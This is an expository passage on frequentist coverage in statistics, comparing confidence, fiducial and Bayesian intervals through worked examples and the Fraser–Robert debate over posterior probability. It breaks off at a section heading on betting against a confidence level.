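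A distribution can give a good 95% interval even if its other intervals are poor, so it is better to record the probability integral transform u = F_x(θ) in every run. If u is uniform at a fixed θ, the one-sided intervals have correct coverage at all levels, and so do the two-sided intervals built from them.

Checking only two-sided intervals can hide errors that offset each other. At θ = 1.13, the interval x/2 ± 1.386 has exactly 95% coverage, but when it misses θ, it almost always lies entirely below it. Its upper limit is above θ in only 95% of samples, rather than the 97.5% it should be, while its lower limit is almost never above θ. That would matter to an engineer who needs to know how large the voltage might be.

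### Why counts rule out exact coverage

If a coin comes up heads with unknown probability p and we toss it 10 times, there are eleven possible counts of heads, so a procedure can produce only eleven intervals. The coverage at p is the total probability of the counts whose intervals contain p. These probabilities change smoothly as p increases, but whenever p passes the end of an interval, a count's entire probability is added to or removed from the total.

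*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives the limits of one such set of intervals, from the posterior for the Jeffreys prior (a density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p))). With no heads in 10 tosses, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.217. For p just below 0.217, the intervals for zero to four heads contain p, and these counts have a total probability of 95.5%. Just above 0.217, the interval for zero heads no longer contains p, and coverage drops to 86.8%. With other intervals, coverage would jump at other values of p, but no fixed set of eleven informative intervals can keep coverage at 95% for every p.

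Larger samples don't remove the jumps quickly. Brown and colleagues examined the interval in most introductory textbooks, which is the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. With 100 tosses, its coverage is 95.2% at p = 0.106 and 91.1% at p = 0.107. At p = 0.5, coverage is 95.1% with 17 tosses but 91.9% with 40. They calculated coverage exactly, at 2,000 values of p for some of their plots. A simulation at ten round values of p could easily have missed the worst drops.

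Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count makes the data continuous and restores exact coverage, but two analysts with the same count would then report different intervals. Without this randomization, the Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees coverage of at least 95%. For this case, Thornton and Xie (2020), in *Bridging Bayesian, frequentist and fiducial inferences using confidence distributions*, replace the confidence distribution with two functions of p, the probability that the count in a new sample exceeds the observed count and the probability that it is at least the observed count. Taking one limit from each function gives the Clopper-Pearson interval, and averaging the two functions gives an approximate confidence distribution.

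Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often far above 95%. For samples of up to 40, they prefer the Jeffreys interval or Edwin Wilson's interval, partly because both have coverage very close to 95% when averaged equally over all values of p. This average is prior-averaged calibration with a uniform prior. The data being discrete doesn't prevent an interval from meeting this weaker criterion, since a posterior for p is continuous and can put exactly 95% of its probability in an interval whatever the count.

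### Fiducial and Bayesian intervals for an unknown number of trials

Generalized fiducial inference is a modern extension of Fisher's argument. It treats the data as a function of the parameter and random numbers with a known distribution. It then draws new random numbers, keeps those that could have produced the observed data, and solves for the parameter. When the data are counts, the solution is usually a set of parameter values instead of a single one.

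Murph, Hannig and Williams (2023), in *Introduction to Generalized Fiducial Inference*, compared this method with a Bayesian analysis on binomial counts with a known success probability p and an unknown number of trials N. For example, N could be the number of animals in an enclosure where a camera detects each animal with probability p on any night. The true N was always 10. They used twelve values of p from 0.01 to 0.99 and samples of 10, 50 and 100 counts, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. Each time they drew 1,000 values of N from the fiducial distribution and 1,000 from the posterior. They recorded the draws' average distance from 10 and measured the coverage of one-sided intervals at all levels.

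The two methods gave almost identical results. They differed slightly when p and the sample were both small, probably because the fiducial method then gives more of its probability to sets of several values of N. For small p, coverage was close to the stated level, with waves caused by the discreteness of the counts. At p = 0.99, intervals of every level, even 20%, contained the true N of 10 every time. This is not a fault in either method, because the data leave almost no doubt about N. Each count equals 10 about 90% of the time and can never exceed 10, so both distributions put nearly all their probability on 10.

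The study supports both methods for N = 10, but it can't rank them, and it leaves other values of N untested.

Murph and colleagues also tried the harder problem of estimating N and p when both are unknown. They used 100 counts per sample, set N to 15 or 75 and p to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and ran 300 simulations per setting. The 95% fiducial intervals had coverage between 96.8% and 100% for N, and between 94.3% and 100% for the mean count Np. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so 94.3% is consistent with 95% coverage but 100% is not.

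Coverage for N was 100% at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, probably for opposite reasons. At p = 0.9 the data nearly determine N. At p = 0.1 the distribution of the counts depends almost entirely on the product Np, so a very large N with a very small p fits almost as well as the true values. The fiducial draws included enormous values of N, and the intervals probably covered the true N because they excluded almost nothing. Murph and colleagues note that a region containing 95% of the fiducial sets might have to be unbounded.

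### Exact coverage from useless procedures

A procedure can have exact 95% coverage at every value of θ without using any data. Suppose we roll a twenty-sided die and report the empty set if it shows 1, and the whole real line otherwise. The report contains θ in 95% of repetitions, whatever θ is. But anyone who sees the report knows whether it contains θ, so 95% confidence isn't justified in either case.

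Banning empty sets doesn't help, because one can replace every empty set with a single value chosen in advance, as *Honest confidence sets under experiment-level failure* (2026) observes for a problem about unknown counts. The set's size stays at zero, and coverage cannot fall. In the die example, one could report "θ = 17" whenever the die shows 1.

Serious procedures can also produce empty sets. Suppose we know that the voltage can't be negative, so we cut off the part of x ± 1.96 below zero. Nothing is left if x is below −1.96, which happens in 2.5% of samples when θ = 0. Reporting the single value 0 in these cases looks more sensible, but it raises coverage at θ = 0 from 95% to 97.5%, so coverage is no longer exact. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) describes the same conflict for another nonnegative parameter. It also shows that one observed interval, from 0 to 2.287,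 could come from a 60%, a 90% or a 95% procedure, so the interval alone does not determine the confidence level.

Whole confidence distributions can be wasteful in the same way. With 25 readings of one voltage, N(x₁, 1), which uses only the first reading, and N(x̄, 1/25), which uses the average x̄ of all the readings, are both exact confidence distributions. But the first gives a 95% interval 3.92 units wide, and the second gives one 0.78 units wide. With n readings, the distribution based on the first reading is √n times as wide as the one based on the average. Using the median reading is less wasteful than using the first. The median's error is also a pivot, so it gives a third exact confidence distribution, about a quarter wider than the one based on the average.

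A parameter can therefore have many confidence distributions. Thornton and Xie compare the definition to that of an unbiased estimator, which also states a property that many estimators can share. Neyman's construction already allows this freedom. For each θ, one chooses any set of samples that has probability 0.95 under that θ, then reports every θ whose set includes the observed sample. Different choices of sets give different procedures, provided the reported values form an interval. *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals* adds the condition that the choice does not depend on the result of the experiment.

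Neyman illustrated this with two readings drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown maximum θ. One can base exact intervals on either the sum of the readings or the larger reading. For readings of 3 and 5, a 95% interval based on the sum runs from 4.5 to 35.8, and one based on the larger reading runs from 5 to 22.4. The first interval is longer, and it includes values between 4.5 and 5 even though θ cannot be less than the larger reading.

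### Length and power

The usual remedy is to require correct coverage first and then prefer the procedure that gives the shortest intervals on average. This rules out the die, whose intervals have infinite expected length, and the distribution based on the first reading. It is similar to choosing the sharpest of several calibrated methods, but expected length, like coverage, is a function of θ. Hjort and Schweder acknowledge that good performance is less clearly defined for an interval or a confidence distribution than for a point estimate or a test.

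The difficulty arises even with a single meter reading x. The interval from the smaller of 0 and x − 1.645 to the larger of 0 and x + 1.645 always contains 0. It contains a positive θ exactly when x is at least θ − 1.645, which has probability 95%, and the same holds for negative θ by symmetry. So its coverage is at least 95% at every θ.

| True θ | Average length of the interval that always contains 0 | Length of x ± 1.96 |
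|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 3.92 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 3.92 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 3.92 |
| 3 | 4.69 | 3.92 |
| 10 | 11.65 | 3.92 |

Neither interval is shorter everywhere. Averaged over the N(0,1) prior, the interval that always contains 0 has length 3.46, compared with 3.92 for the other, but under a widely spread prior it is much longer on average. The coverage guarantee holds without a prior, but choosing between these two procedures by average length requires one. One could avoid the prior by requiring both limits to rise by one unit when the reading rises by one unit. Among intervals of that kind, x ± 1.96 is the shortest. The requirement is reasonable when no voltage is special, but it doesn't follow from coverage.

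Neyman instead measured shortness by how often an interval contains values other than the true one. Expected length is this false coverage added up over all values. Neyman's shortest system has the smallest chance of containing each false value, whatever the true value is. The intervals based on the larger reading have this property for the uniform readings above, but Neyman proved that no system has it for most smooth models, including the normal. In the normal case, the one-sided interval from x − 1.645 upwards contains a value two units below the truth 36% of the time, compared with 48% for x ± 1.96. It contains a value two units above the truth over 99.9% of the time, again compared with 48%. Neyman therefore required that an interval contain the true value more often than any false one, which excludes the one-sided interval.

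The problem is easier for confidence distributions because one can compare each side of the truth separately. *Confidence distribution (CD)* (2007) measures precision by how much probability a distribution puts on values far from the truth. With 25 readings, the distribution based on the first reading puts on average 72% of its probability more than half a unit from the true voltage, compared with 8% for the one based on the average of all 25. The distribution based on the average also has more power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. If the true voltage is 0.5, it gives more than 95% probability to a positive voltage in 80% of samples, compared with 13% for the distribution based on the first reading.

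*Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors* proves that there is a uniformly most powerful confidence distribution if a single statistic contains all the information about the parameter and larger values of that statistic always favour larger values of the parameter. For the meter, this is the distribution based on the average reading. This result settles the choice among exact confidence distributions in many textbook models, but its conditions are strict. *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"* (2012) gives a simple problem in which another method with correct coverage produces smaller regions on average than the confidence distribution.

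With counts, no exact confidence distribution exists, so we can't use the theorem to choose one. Brown and colleagues compared the expected lengths of four intervals for 25 tosses. Wilson's interval was shortest for p between 0.21 and 0.79, and the Jeffreys interval was shortest for p between 0.133 and 0.21 or between 0.79 and 0.867. Closer to 0 or 1, the textbook interval was shortest, but its coverage there is so poor that they did not consider it a serious candidate. They therefore had to weigh length against errors in coverage when recommending an interval.

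There is no agreed way to weigh coverage against interval length. With one reading x, the posterior interval x/2 ± 1.386 is 29% shorter than x ± 1.96, and it also has higher coverage when θ is within 1.13 of zero. Someone who knows that the voltage is in that range would do better to use the posterior interval. But it fails the requirement of coverage at every θ because its coverage is too low at θ = 3, and it would still fail if its coverage were too low only at a million volts.

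## When Bayesian and fiducial distributions have correct coverage

For the meter reading, N(x,1) is the fiducial distribution, the confidence distribution and the posterior under a flat prior, and its intervals have exact coverage. In other models the three distributions can differ. A fiducial distribution for a single parameter has exact coverage in every continuous model that meets the conditions of Fisher's method, because F(T, θ) is then uniformly distributed for every θ. *Higher order asymptotics of Generalized Fiducial Distribution* (2016) proves the same for generalized fiducial inference based on a one-dimensional statistic. A theorem that Dennis Lindley published in 1958 explains why posteriors have exact coverage much less often.

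### Lindley's theorem

Lindley asked when a fiducial distribution is also the posterior for some prior. Write f(t | θ) for the density of the statistic T, which is ∂F/∂t, and m(t) for its density averaged over the prior π(θ). The fiducial density is −∂F/∂θ and the posterior density is π(θ)f(t | θ)/m(t). Setting them equal and rearranging gives

−(1/π(θ)) · ∂F/∂θ = (1/m(t)) · ∂F/∂t

Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2015) explain in *Fiducial and Posterior Sampling* that every solution has the form F = S(G(t) − H(θ)), where G is the integral of m, H is the integral of π, and S is some distribution function. So G(T) equals H(θ) plus an error whose distribution does not depend on θ. This is a location family, like the meter problem but on a new scale. In one-parameter problems, therefore, a fiducial distribution is a posterior only if we can transform the data and the parameter so that the model becomes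 "parameter plus error". The matching prior is flat for H(θ) over the whole real line, so it is always improper.

Taraldsen and Lindqvist also prove a more general sufficient condition for the posterior to equal the fiducial distribution. The condition is that when the parameter is drawn from the prior and the error is held fixed, the data have the same distribution whatever the value of the error. With x = θ + e and a flat prior on θ, x is also flat for every e, so observing x gives no information about e. This is the independence of pivot and data that Dawid identified as the disputed assumption in Fisher's argument. It holds for the flat prior but not for an N(0,1) prior.

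Fisher's first example, the correlation coefficient, is not a location family. Taraldsen and Lindqvist report that no prior on the correlation alone, combined with the sample correlation, gives a posterior equal to Fisher's fiducial distribution, although the fiducial limits have exact coverage. They conjecture that the shape parameter of a gamma distribution is another such case.

### Updating a fiducial distribution

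Lindley took the theorem as an objection to fiducial inference. If a fiducial distribution is a probability distribution for θ, it should be usable as the prior for the next observation. This can fail outside location families, but it works for the meter. Using N(x,1) as the prior and then observing y gives a normal distribution with mean (x+y)/2 and variance 1/2, which is also the fiducial distribution from both readings together.

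Suppose that waiting times have the density θ²(1 + x)e^(−θx)/(1 + θ). The fiducial density from one observation x is proportional to

θe^(−θx) · [(1 + x)(1 + θ) + 1]/(1 + θ)²

If we use this as the prior for a second observation y, we multiply it by θ²e^(−θy)/(1 + θ). The exponentials combine into e^(−θ(x + y)), which is symmetric in x and y, but the square bracket contains only x, the first observation. The probability that θ is below 1 is 0.36 if the waiting times are 0.1 and then 1.9, and 0.34 if they come in the opposite order. The gap is small, but there should be none, because the order of two independent observations gives no information about θ.

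Bowater draws the opposite conclusion in *The fiducial-Bayes fusion* (2023). If the fiducial distribution from x and the one from x and y together are both sound, Bowater argues, then a Bayesian update that does not turn the first into the second is a counterexample to the use of Bayes' theorem. Bowater considers the justification for using the theorem in such problems weak. A fiducialist can avoid the inconsistency by going back to the full data each time, but then the distribution cannot serve as a summary for later use, which is one reason people want a probability distribution.

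### Two exponential observations

Suppose that two light bulbs of the same type fail after 4 and 6 months, and that lifetimes have an exponential distribution with unknown mean θ. The sum of the lifetimes, s = 10, contains all the information about θ. Since doubling θ doubles every lifetime, V = s/θ is a pivot. V has density ve^(−v) and exceeds v with probability (1 + v)e^(−v).

The fiducial argument uses the same distribution for V after the data are observed and sets θ = s/V. V is below 4.74 with probability 0.95 and above 0.355 with probability 0.95. The 95% lower limit for θ is therefore s/4.74, or 2.1 months, and the 95% upper limit is s/0.355, or 28 months. Both limits have exact coverage because V has this distribution for every θ.

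Taking logarithms gives log s = log θ + log V, so the distributions of log s form a location family with parameter log θ. By Lindley's theorem, the matching prior is flat for log θ, which means it is proportional to 1/θ for θ itself. Indeed, multiplying the likelihood θ⁻²e^(−s/θ) by 1/θ gives θ⁻³e^(−s/θ), which is the fiducial density up to a constant.

With a prior that is flat in θ, the posterior is proportional to θ⁻²e^(−s/θ) instead. Under this posterior V has the density e^(−v), which puts too much probability on small values of V and hence on large values of θ. The 95% lower limit moves up to s/2.996, or 3.3 months. It lies below the true mean whenever V is less than 2.996, and the actual probability of that is

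1 − (1 + 2.996)e^(−2.996) = 0.80

The upper limit is s/0.0513, or 195 months, and its coverage is 1.0513 × 0.95, or 99.9%. These figures hold at every θ. If a buyer relied on the flat prior's 95% lower limits for the mean lifetime, the true mean would fall below the limit one time in five, even though the flat prior may look like the more neutral of the two.

### How fast the error shrinks

With more bulbs, the prior matters less. The table gives the coverage of the flat-prior limits, and of the central 90% interval between them, for three sample sizes.

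| Number of lifetimes | 95% lower limit | 95% upper limit | Central 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.0% | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 97.8% | 88.8% |
| 100 | 93.9% | 96.0% | 89.9% |

As the sample grows from 10 to 100 lifetimes, the error in the lower limit falls from 4.0 to 1.1 points, close to the factor of √10 expected if the error is proportional to 1/√n. The two-sided error falls about tenfold, in proportion to 1/n, because the errors in the two limits have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Almost any prior would therefore look good in a large sample if judged by two-sided intervals. *J. K. Ghosh's contribution to statistics* (2008) notes that every reasonable prior matches at the coarsest level of approximation, so singling one out requires a finer comparison, for which one-sided limits are the natural choice.

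B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers showed in 1963 that, in models with one parameter and a sample of size n, one-sided posterior limits generally have coverage errors of order 1/√n under a smooth prior, but of order 1/n under the Jeffreys prior. *Objective Priors* (2011) gives the result in its usual form, that the Jeffreys prior is the unique "first-order matching prior" when there are no other unknown parameters.

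The Jeffreys prior is proportional to √I(θ), where the Fisher information I(θ) measures how well one observation distinguishes θ from nearby values. In a large sample, the best estimate of θ is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√(nI(θ)), which usually changes with θ. If we switch to a new scale φ = g(θ), where g has slope √I(θ), the standard deviation becomes about √I(θ)/√(nI(θ)) = 1/√n everywhere. This is approximately the meter problem, where a flat prior is right, and a flat prior for φ is the Jeffreys prior for θ. For exponential lifetimes, I(θ) is 1/θ², so the Jeffreys prior is again 1/θ. That model is exactly a location family on the log scale, so the coverage error is zero instead of order 1/n.

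The theorem assumes continuous data. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) warns against applying it carelessly to counts. The jumps in coverage found by Brown and colleagues shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, and no prior removes them.

### Several unknown parameters

The Jeffreys prior does less well when there is more than one unknown. For a normal sample with unknown mean and variance, the joint prior for the mean and σ² is proportional to (σ²)^(−3/2). *Deterministic Objective Bayesian Analysis for Spatial Models* (2023) finds that the resulting intervals for the variance have poor coverage. This happens because the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean, divided by σ², has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, but the posterior gives it n, as if the mean were known. With three observations, the 95% upper limit is above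 the true variance 84% of the time, and the 95% lower limit is below it 98% of the time.

The prior 1/σ for the mean and σ restores the missing degree of freedom. According to DiCiccio, Kuffner and Young, in *A simple analysis of the exact probability matching prior*, it gives exactly correct coverage for the location or the scale in any model with just these two parameters. It is an example of a right Haar prior. Such a prior often exists when shifts, rescalings or similar transformations connect all members of a model, and it respects those transformations. Taraldsen and Lindqvist show that the posterior under a right Haar prior is both the fiducial distribution and a confidence distribution. Podobnik and Živko (2008), in *On Probabilistic Parametric Inference*, use the same kind of invariance to derive a factor that multiplies the likelihood, but refuse to call it a prior because they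 hold that noninformative priors lead to inconsistencies.

There is no general recipe for models without such symmetry. In 1965, Peers found the equation that a prior must satisfy for first-order matching of one chosen parameter. *Objective Bayes, conditional inference and the signed root likelihood ratio statistic* (2015) points out that the solution is often not unique. If the other parameters are orthogonal to the chosen one (the Fisher information has no cross terms between it and them), multiplying a solution by any function of the other parameters gives another solution. Requiring a smaller error, of order n^(−3/2), narrows the choice.

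The prior that gives correct coverage also depends on which quantity one wants to estimate. *Objective priors for the bivariate normal model* (2008) compares eight priors for pairs of correlated measurements and checks which of them give correct coverage for the means, the standard deviations, the correlation and other quantities. Fiducial distributions also depend on the quantity of interest. *Fiducial, confidence and objective Bayesian posterior distributions for a multidimensional parameter* (Veronese and Melilli, 2016) builds them one parameter at a time, and the result can change with the order of the parameters.

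The largest failures occur when the unknown is a whole curve. Wasserman (2011), in *Frasian Inference*, considers estimating a distribution function without assuming a model for its shape. A band of ±0.136 around the observed proportions in a sample of 100 contains the entire true function at least 95% of the time, whatever that function is. The usual Bayesian method uses a Dirichlet process prior, and the worst-case coverage of its 95% bands is generally zero.

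### Fraser's case against posterior probability

Donald Fraser, a statistician at Toronto, built a general argument from results like these. Lindley had shown that posterior and fiducial distributions disagree outside location families, and blamed fiducial inference. Fraser (2011), in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?*, replied that the theorem counts equally against Bayesian inference. His argument has five steps.

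1. The formula for conditional probability takes two distributions, one for θ and one for the data given θ. Its result describes the world only if both of these do.
2. If θ came from a random source with a known distribution, the formula applies and nobody objects.
3. In most applications there is no such source, and the prior is a mathematical device. The formula then gives no reason to treat its result as a probability.
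4. One can still test the result. A distribution for θ implies limits at every level, and the model determines how often those limits are correct at each θ.
5. Limits from a confidence distribution are correct at the stated rate in every continuous one-parameter model. Posterior limits are in general correct at that rate only in location families, with the prior that is flat on the location scale.

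Fraser concluded that a posterior is a convenient but sometimes badly wrong approximation to a confidence distribution. The name "quick and dirty" for this kind of approximation comes from John Tukey's term for rough but fast methods of exploring data.

To make the fifth step precise, Fraser derived the prior that would make posterior and confidence limits agree. This prior is the rate at which the observation changes with θ when its percentile is held fixed, evaluated at the observed data. Outside location families, the rate depends on the data, so it cannot be a true prior. In one of Fraser's examples, the observation y is normal with mean θ and variance 1 + γθ²/2n, where γ measures the departure from a location family. The required prior is approximately exp(γ(y − θ)θ/2n), which depends on y.

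In this example, the Jeffreys prior gives a posterior that is correctly centred but too wide by a factor of about 1 + γ/4n. With γ = 1 and n = 10, the 95% lower limit covers about 95.4% of the time. An extra term in the prior could remove the error at the 95% level, but the 5% level would need the opposite term, so no single prior is right at both. Fraser called this impossibility "a stunning revelation", but few users of a 95% limit would notice an error of about 0.4 percentage points. *The predictive discrepancy* (2026) finds a similar dependence on the probability level in forecasts of new observations, where a matching prior usually exists for only one chosen level at a time.

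Fraser's example with a bounded parameter is more serious. Suppose the voltage cannot be negative, and the prior is flat from zero upwards. The posterior is N(x,1) with the negative part removed and the rest rescaled to total one. All of its lower limits are above zero, so if the true voltage is zero, the 95% lower limit is wrong every time. Its coverage is 67% at a true voltage of 0.1 and 94.6% at 1. Taking more readings would not change the coverage at zero. Fraser also showed that posterior limits for nonlinear functions of several parameters can have coverage errors of order 1/√n.

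### Replies and rejoinder

Christian Robert rejected the fourth step. In the published *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"*, Robert argued that a credible interval is correct if it follows from its posterior, and that Bayesians do not promise a success rate over samples that nobody has observed. On this view, a prior is a "reference measure" that makes probability statements possible, and asking whether it is real misses the point. Robert was satisfied with the posterior in the bounded example because it gives no probability to negative voltages, which are impossible there. The confidence distribution does not exclude them by itself. For a reading of −1, N(−1,1) puts 84% of its probability below zero, and moving that probability to the boundary gives a 0.84 probability that the voltage is exactly zero.

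Robert's position is consistent, but it is a defence only for people who make no claim about reliability. When someone publishes a 95% lower limit from a flat prior chosen because no other was available, readers will usually take it to mean that such limits are correct about 95% of the time.

Kesar Singh and Minge Xie disagreed with Fraser more mildly. In their contribution to the discussion, they called it debatable whether Bayesians should worry about coverage and objected to treating "confidence" and "fiducial" as synonyms. They regard a confidence distribution as an estimator of θ. A point estimate uses one number, an interval uses two, and a confidence distribution uses a whole function. It is not a distribution of θ, because θ has no distribution. This view removes the mystery from fiducial probability, but it also removes most of what Fisher wanted, because an estimator can have good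 coverage without giving the probability of any statement about θ once the data are observed.

Tong Zhang criticized the fifth step by arguing that a procedure can have correct coverage and still use the data poorly. In one example from Zhang's reply, θ can only be 0 or 1, and the observation is N(0, σ₀²) if θ = 0 and N(1, σ₁²) if θ = 1. With σ₀ = 10 and σ₁ = 0.1, keeping the central 90% of each distribution gives a confidence region that contains 0 if the observation is within 16.4 of 0, and contains 1 if it is within 0.16 of 1. An observation of 1.05 is about 89 times as likely under θ = 1, but the region contains both values. When θ = 1, the region contains 1.9 values on average. A better procedure drops 0 from the region whenever 1 is in it, and compensates by keeping 0 for a few more extreme observations. It has the same 90% coverage at both values of θ, and its region never contains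 more than one of them. Zhang attributed the problem to the construction, which includes or excludes each value of θ based only on the distribution of the data under that value, without comparing it with the alternatives. Bayes' theorem makes this comparison automatically.

Fraser answered the critics in *Rejoinder to "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"* (2011) by imagining an oracle who can see the true parameter in a long series of applications. The oracle finds that 95% of the 95% confidence limits are correct. For posterior limits, the figure is also 95% if the true parameters happen to follow the prior, but generally differs if they do not. Fraser thought it a mistake to give up a method that always achieves the stated 95% for one that relies on the prior happening to be right. Fraser conceded to Zhang that the choice of pivot needs justification, but doubted whether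 "optimality" was the right name for the criteria. Fraser also accepted that a distribution for several parameters at once is "inherently a contradiction", whether it comes from a prior or from a pivot.

However, the oracle's result depends on which cases it counts. When the voltages are drawn from N(0,1), the confidence method has correct coverage over the whole series but not among the cases with readings near 2, as the calibration checks under that prior showed. The posterior has correct coverage under both ways of counting, but only because its prior is the distribution the voltages are drawn from.

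### Whether a confidence distribution has a target

Robert (2013), in *Comments on "Confidence distribution, the frequentist distribution estimator of a parameter"*, later turned the criticism on confidence distributions themselves, complaining that they lack "a proper target". A posterior is determined by the prior and the data, whereas many different functions can satisfy the property that defines a confidence distribution. Robert argues that if a confidence distribution equals a posterior for some genuine prior, it would be better to choose and defend that prior openly, and that if it does not, it violates the rules of probability and can be expected to behave badly.

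Lindley's theorem shows that the second case is common. How damaging this is depends on how the distribution is used. The fiducial distribution for the waiting times breaks the rules because updating it gives two answers, but its limits from a single observation still have exact coverage. Robert first called the agreement in location families a coincidence, in reply to Fraser. When Xie and Singh later said the same, Robert replied that there must be deeper reasons and cited Welch and Peers. The later view seems right, since Taraldsen and Lindqvist's condition explains the agreement by the symmetry of the model.

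Hjort and Schweder defend confidence distributions because these need no prior. They accept that Bayes' formula correctly updates a trustworthy prior, but they see a problem when nobody trusts the prior or when several priors are equally legitimate. Their example comes from the Nobel lecture of the economist Christopher Sims, who estimated a macroeconomic model coefficient that theory required to be nonnegative. The unrestricted estimate was negative. Sims used a flat prior and got a posterior entirely on positive values, whereas the confidence distribution puts probability 0.90 on exactly zero. This is the same problem as in the bounded voltage example, and the two methods give a policymaker very different impressions of the same data.

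Hjort and Schweder concede Robert's point that a confidence distribution is a way of presenting a family of confidence regions. They also concede that applying ordinary probability calculations to a confidence distribution does not always produce another one. They still suggest that being a confidence distribution might be "the gold standard" for distributions that express knowledge about a parameter, at least for Bayesians who choose their priors by formal rules.

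### Whether the coverage standard is circular

Confidence distributions have correct coverage by definition. If coverage is also the standard for judging parameter distributions, no other method can do better, so finding that confidence methods do well is uninformative. The same is true of posteriors when calibration is averaged over parameters drawn from the Bayesian's own prior. Fraser's fifth step is open to this objection insofar as it ranks the two approaches by exact coverage alone.

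The charge has less force when coverage is used to test distributions derived by other arguments. The definition of a posterior doesn't determine whether a flat prior or the prior 1/θ will give reliable limits for the mean lifetime of a bulb. Calculating the coverage shows that only one of them does. Fiducial distributions can fail the test too, and *Fiducial theory and optimal inference* (2013) stresses that they are not confidence distributions in general. The best-known case is the difference between the means of two normal samples with unknown and possibly unequal variances. With two observations in each sample, the 95% fiducial interval covers the true difference 95% of the time if one variance is negligible, but 99.6% if the variances are equal.

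A Bayesian who is unsure of the prior also has a reason to want correct coverage, one that does not presuppose a confidence method. As Neyman noted, coverage that holds at every θ also holds on average under any prior, so it holds whatever distribution produced the parameters. *Discussion of "Objective Priors"* (2011) argues that a formal rule for choosing priors should preserve some property that a well-calibrated personal prior would have had, and suggests that probability matching does so in a sense. This supports coverage as one requirement among others, which is a weaker claim than Fraser's.

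Wasserman agrees with Fraser on the need to check coverage, and shows how a prior can still help when coverage is required. To predict a new observation, he adds each candidate value to the data in turn and uses the prior and model to compute how probable each data point is given the enlarged sample. He keeps the candidate unless it is among the least probable 5%. Because the new observation is equally likely to have any rank among the data points, the resulting region has at least 95% coverage whatever the prior, even if the model is wrong. A better prior makes the region smaller.

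## Coverage in the case at hand

Coverage is an average over all the samples a model could produce. Some of those samples are far more informative about the parameter than others, and the data often show which kind we have. We then have to decide whether to average over every possible sample or only those like the observed one. This is a version of the reference-class problem, which Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, trace to John Venn, who pointed out in 1876 that any individual thing belongs to an indefinite number of classes.

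*Coherent frequentism* (Bickel, 2018) gives the example of a car model for which 99.5% of new cars have speedometers accurate to within one mile per hour. A driver with no other information can be very confident in their own speedometer. But if it shows 10 miles per hour when the car is parked, the 99.5% no longer applies to it.

### A measurement with one of two meters

In 1958 Cox described an experiment with two instruments. Suppose a coin toss decides whether we measure a voltage θ with a precise meter or a crude one, whose errors have standard deviations of 1 and 10 respectively. We know which meter we used. If it reads x, the obvious 95% interval is x ± 1.96 for the precise meter and x ± 19.6 for the crude one.

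Another procedure reports x ± 2.72 with the precise meter and x ± 16.8 with the crude one. These intervals contain θ 99.4% and 90.6% of the time respectively, so their coverage over both meters is 95% at every θ. Their average length is 19.5 units, compared with 21.6 for the obvious intervals. If we require correct coverage and then minimise average length, we should choose this procedure over the obvious one. But someone who used the crude meter would then report 95% coverage for an interval that contains θ only 90.6% of the time with that meter. Cox proposed calculating coverage only over measurements made with the meter actually used.

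The coin toss is an ancillary statistic, a function of the data whose distribution does not depend on the parameter θ. It carries no information about θ by itself, but it shows how precise the measurement is.

### Two readings with a bounded error

An ancillary statistic can also come from the readings themselves. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform between θ − 1/2 and θ + 1/2. Each reading is equally likely to fall on either side of θ, so the interval between them contains θ half the time, which makes it an exact 50% confidence interval.

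Let r be the distance between the readings. Its distribution is the same for every θ, so it is ancillary. For a given r, the midpoint of the readings is uniform over a stretch of length 1 − r centred on θ. The interval contains θ when the midpoint is within r/2 of θ. This has probability r/(1 − r) if r is below 1/2. If r is 1/2 or more, the interval always contains θ.

| Distance r between the readings | Coverage of the interval between them |
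|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.40 | 67% |
| 0.50 or more | 100% |

The flat-prior posterior gives these figures directly. Every θ within half a unit of both readings has the same likelihood, and all other values have likelihood zero, so the posterior is uniform from the larger reading minus 1/2 to the smaller reading plus 1/2, a range of length 1 − r. The interval between the readings covers r/(1 − r) of that range when r is below 1/2, and all of it otherwise.

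*Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits* (Cousins, 2011) compares the pair 0.99 and 1.01 with the pair 0.51 and 1.49. The first pair allows any θ from 0.51 to 1.49, while the second restricts θ to between 0.99 and 1.01. Both pairs average 1, so an exact 95% interval based only on the average runs from 0.61 to 1.39 for both. This type of interval contains θ in 79% of samples whose two values are 0.02 apart, like the first pair, and in all samples whose values are 0.98 apart, like the second. Cousins notes that procedures chosen for their power also fail to distinguish the two pairs.

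Richard Morey and colleagues centred *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Confidence Intervals* (2016) on this problem. In their version, two bubbles rise from random points along a ten-metre submersible, and rescuers have to find a hatch at its centre. They compared several procedures for constructing 50% confidence intervals and showed that a narrow interval need not mean precise knowledge. When the bubbles mark the ends of the interval, the narrowest intervals come from the least informative samples. They advised against using confidence theory to justify interval estimates. In a reply to an earlier survey by the same group, Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich objected that the survey had given misleading advice about interpreting confidence intervals.

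Bickel offers a more practical defence. Statisticians tend to avoid intervals with known pathologies, and the confidence level before the data arrive can approximate the confidence appropriate afterwards. For a 95% interval, the approximation is adequate only if 19 to 1 would be roughly fair odds that the interval contains the parameter, given everything known about the sample. The interval between the two readings fails this condition badly, but many ordinary intervals meet it even though their conditional coverage differs slightly from the stated level.

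### Betting against a confidence level

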